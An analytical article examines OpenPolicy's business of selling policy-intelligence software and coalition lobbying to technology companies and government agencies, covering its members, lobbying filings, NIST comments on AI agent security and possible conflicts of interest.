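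The business was already broader than that. Elazari said in the same interview that some customers mainly wanted to follow policy and use it in their marketing, and that many were "eager for federal marketing". She and Uzan had ruled out a consultancy, which they thought could not grow enough, and selling software alone, because influencing policy required experts and a coalition.

Over the next two years, OpenPolicy put more emphasis on increasing its customers' revenue. The company description that Alice published in July 2025 still promised innovators "a seat at the table", but also said the software would find them new sources of income. By mid-2026 the reseller Carahsoft was promoting OpenPolicy to two kinds of buyer. Carahsoft's *The Policy Intelligence Your Commercial Teams Aren't Receiving* is for companies whose government affairs staff know about coming rules but don't tell the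 sales teams. Its *Real-Time Policy Intelligence Built for Government Agencies* is for government agencies. Elazari had hinted at this second market in 2024, when she said governments were interested in using the software to see what other governments were doing.

### From an alert to a company's decision

OpenPolicy's pitch to agencies centers on "Policy Opportunity Management". This is much the same ranked feed that companies get, but matched to an agency's programs, budgets and legal obligations instead of a company's products and customers.

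Suppose a federal department proposes that every AI agent it buys must keep a record of its actions for a year. A startup sells the department an agent that answers IT help requests, but the agent's records last only 30 days. Going by Carahsoft's descriptions, OpenPolicy's software would identify the proposal, rank it high for this startup, and show it on a dashboard called the Action Board. An employee could ask the AI assistant, Policy Agent, what the draft requires, and a tool for comparing products with regulations would flag that the agent doesn't keep records long enough.

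The startup's product manager can budget for more storage. Its sales staff can have the assistant write talking points and replies to customers' objections, which Carahsoft lists among the popular uses. Its marketing team can have the website checked against the new policy. If the founders think a year is too long, they can ask OpenPolicy's coalition to propose 90 days. If they already keep records for a year and their competitors do not, they might prefer to support the draft.

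Current AI models can do most of the reading and comparing in this example. It is harder to predict whether the department will keep the requirement, so a startup that rebuilds its product around a draft may waste its money. Carahsoft gives no figures on how often the software misses an important proposal or ranks a trivial one too high.

General-purpose AI assistants can also summarize a draft rule and compare it with a product, and they are improving. If they become good enough, they may spread this kind of knowledge more widely than OpenPolicy does. OpenPolicy would then have to rely more on its experts and coalition, which are harder to copy but also harder to offer to everyone.

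### What members hope to gain

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, described a trip to Washington with OpenPolicy in *Bridging Innovation and Policy*, an undated post that seems to be from 2025. Over two days, the group met 11 members of Congress from both chambers, along with their staff. After introductions at each meeting, the visitors tried to find out which topics the office cared about. They discussed AI agents, critical infrastructure, and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers).

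Few startups could arrange 11 such meetings on their own, so this is good evidence that OpenPolicy can provide access. Zenity's employee used the meetings to urge the government to adopt a baseline security standard for AI. She also argued that insider-threat programs, which organizations built around human employees, should cover AI agents too. Both ideas are sensible and could bring Zenity customers. Some of what she told the offices had little to do with Zenity's products, such as her point that most organizations still struggle to keep a list of their most valuable systems and data, a basic step in any security program. She did not report that any office had promised to act.

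Knox Systems had a more direct commercial reason to join. Knox runs a cloud service that helps software companies through FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud products before agencies use them. It announced its membership on April 24, 2025, in *Knox Joins the OpenPolicy Ecosystem to Accelerate Government Access to Cutting-Edge Software*. Knox's chief executive, Irina Denisenko, said in a blog version, *Knox Joins OpenPolicy to Accelerate Government Access to Cutting-Edge Software and AI*, that membership would let the company fit its product development and sales to emerging policy.

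Apparently in the second half of 2026, Knox began offering OpenPolicy's software to its own customers to help them build government relations programs. OpenPolicy also obtained a FedRAMP certification through Knox at Class C, the middle level. Knox is therefore a coalition member, a supplier and a sales channel for OpenPolicy. This is not improper, but it makes Knox's praise weak evidence of how well OpenPolicy works.

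David Redekop, who hosted Elazari on The Defender's Log in 2026, was even more open about what he wanted. His company, ADAMnetworks, is an OpenPolicy partner and favors blocking all network traffic a customer has not specifically allowed. He told Elazari that "the more you can help us with that becoming part of policy", the sooner they could protect the public. He was asking for help making his company's approach an official expectation, though he may well be right about the security benefit.

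Redekop also gave an example that supports Elazari's public-interest argument. On her advice, ADAMnetworks had taken its findings about an attack method to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which asked for more detail and received recordings of the network traffic. An agency can use this kind of evidence whether or not it likes the company's product.

### Fees and lobbyists

Carahsoft's product pages list no prices, and the cost of membership does not appear in Elazari's interviews or the members' accounts. The total number of members is also unclear. The closest figure is from 2024, when Elazari said that about 10 of the 68 companies that had just signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary promise to build safer software, came from OpenPolicy's "ecosystem". Her figure excludes any members that did not sign, and "ecosystem" could include partners as well as paying customers.

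The website congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying disclosures, lists OpenPolicy as a client of the firm E2C Strategies and its lobbyist Emily Coyle, a former legislative director for Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz. Two reports signed by Coyle cover the same distinctive mix of issues and are very probably about her work for OpenPolicy. The issues in Coyle's *Lobbying Report* (2025), dated December 13, include secure AI, post-quantum cryptography, proposed security requirements for internet-connected devices in the annual defense bill, and "regulatory harmonization", which usually means getting agencies to align overlapping rules. That report lists only the two houses of Congress as targets. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), dated March 22, adds the Executive Office of the President.

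OpenPolicy offers an alternative to hiring a lobbyist, but it has hired one itself. This is consistent with its model, since members who could not each afford a lobbyist can share one. It does not fit as well with SiliconANGLE's description of a technology company disrupting traditional lobbying. The newest filing on congress.wiki has the code "1T", which probably means that E2C ended the engagement in the first quarter of 2026, though OpenPolicy may have found other representation since. Lobbying firms have to estimate their income from each client, but that estimate would not show what members pay OpenPolicy.

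### Information sharing and faster attacks

OpenPolicy has recently supported a cause much broader than its members' products, the renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law, known as CISA 2015 but separate from the agency CISA, gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about threats. Elazari told The Defender's Log that OpenPolicy had sent Congress comments and letters supporting renewal. She argued that companies need to feel safe sharing what they know because an attack on one organization can quickly become critical for many others. She had made a similar case for hackers with Disclose.io.

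The law's original term ended in September 2025. Elazari said it had been renewed for a year and that industry was pushing for a longer reauthorization. A one-year renewal from that date would have expired in fall 2026, so whether the protections still apply depends on what Congress did after she spoke.

She also argued that attackers who use AI have made slow, paper-based compliance obsolete. She proposed "policy-as-code", which turns requirements into a form that software can check automatically. This goes further than OpenPolicy's 2024 request to NIST for machine-readable controls. She expected regulators to use AI to find violations. She also wanted rules on penetration testing (hiring experts to try to break into a system) to accept automated tools.

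The urgency is justified, but faster compliance is only useful if the requirements are good. Redekop complained in the same conversation that organizations check every box and still get breached. Software that checked compliance every minute would catch lapses sooner, but it would not identify missing requirements. The argument for urgency also benefits OpenPolicy, because companies need more help following rules as they change faster and become more fragmented.

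### The 2026 consultation on AI agents

OpenPolicy has kept commenting to NIST under the Trump administration. Comments to NIST's CAISI on securing AI agents were due by March 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments and listed one from the "OpenPolicy Coalition". That comment addressed all five of NIST's main topics, including threats, how to assess an agent's security and how to monitor agents in use. The White House had asked for comments on its AI Action Plan a year earlier. Neither Elazari's 2026 interview nor the members' accounts mention a response from OpenPolicy to that request, though it may have sent one.

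By 2026 OpenPolicy was one of many respondents, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elazari's former employer Intel and her former trade association, ITI. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common recommendations included giving agents as few permissions as possible and controlling them while they run. OpenPolicy had asked NIST for run-time checks two years earlier, when they were harder to find in NIST's guidance. That makes its early advice look better, but so many companies now sell or use such controls that their popularity is little evidence of OpenPolicy's influence.

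Wallsten and Oh Lam also asked how security standards for agents would affect competition, a question most of the responses ignored. Complying costs small companies relatively more, and a standard built around one design favors the companies that already use it. They argued that voluntary guidance rarely stays voluntary, because courts, government buyers and insurers start to treat it as the normal level of care. They did not think any one company could currently dictate the result, since the comments came from many parts of the industry.

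According to their review, only ACT, which had opposed Elazari at the Copyright Office, directly warned that the guidance could shut out small developers. OpenPolicy did not, although it presents itself as the voice of smaller innovators, perhaps because so many of its members are security vendors. Its lobbying on overlapping rules shows that it cares about compliance costs, but security vendors can support harmonizing rules more easily than reducing their number.

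### Selling to agencies and companies at once

The department in the earlier example could become an OpenPolicy customer. One of its officials might then ask the AI assistant how other agencies treat records kept by AI agents while OpenPolicy's coalition was telling the department to shorten the period from a year to 90 days. Carahsoft says the government version can search an agency's internal documents as well as public sources. OpenPolicy could in principle tilt the assistant's answers toward its members' position or learn what the agency was planning, but there is no sign that it has done either. A reseller's listing and a FedRAMP certification do not show that any agency has bought the software.

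OpenPolicy can reasonably reply that its assistant cites sources, so an official can check an answer, that its comments to agencies are generally public, and that large technology companies have long lobbied the same government that buys their products. But a company that sells email services to a department does not usually advise it on which policies deserve its attention. FedRAMP does not resolve this concern, because it covers a service's security, not the neutrality of its advice.

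Carahsoft does not mention in its pitch to agencies that OpenPolicy also organizes companies to influence policy. OpenPolicy could reduce the conflict by publishing rules that keep its advocacy staff away from agency data, and by having the software notify officials when the coalition has taken a position on the subject they are asking about. It may already have such rules internally, but publishing them would give agencies and the public more reason to trust them.

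### Who gets a voice

Elazari calls this "democratizing". In the 2024 interview, one of theCUBE's hosts described HiddenLayer and Armis as smaller organizations that generally lack influence. Elazari later said that Armis had its own government affairs staff and coalitions, and used OpenPolicy to get more done. Axonius, another early signatory, was also a large company by then. She counted "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion, among those missing from policymaking. She thought OpenPolicy had only one customer at the seed stage, when a startup is raising its first serious money.

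The customers Elazari named in 2026 included the cloud security company Wiz and the data company Snowflake, and she said Fortune 500 organizations used the software to plan ahead. OpenPolicy widens access beyond the few technology giants with big policy teams, but most of the new participants seem to be companies that can afford it.

Lasso Security is the best counterexample. Elazari believed it was the smallest company to sign the Secure by Design pledge, and it had entered NIST's AI consortium through OpenPolicy's coalition. In 2026 it sent NIST its own comment on AI agents. Lasso may have learned to do this without OpenPolicy's help, but its path is what OpenPolicy's model should produce if it works. Elazari can also argue that larger members help pay for work that benefits smaller ones.

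Trade associations such as ITI usually belong to their members, who pay dues and choose a board, while OpenPolicy is a private company with outside investors. Its members have no publicly known vote on what it says in their name, but they can speak for themselves in meetings, as Zenity did, and leave if they disagree. The association model guarantees little, though, since ACT speaks for small developers but gets much of its money from Apple. OpenPolicy may well have broader funding than ACT, and it could show this by publishing its member list and the share of revenue from its largest customers.
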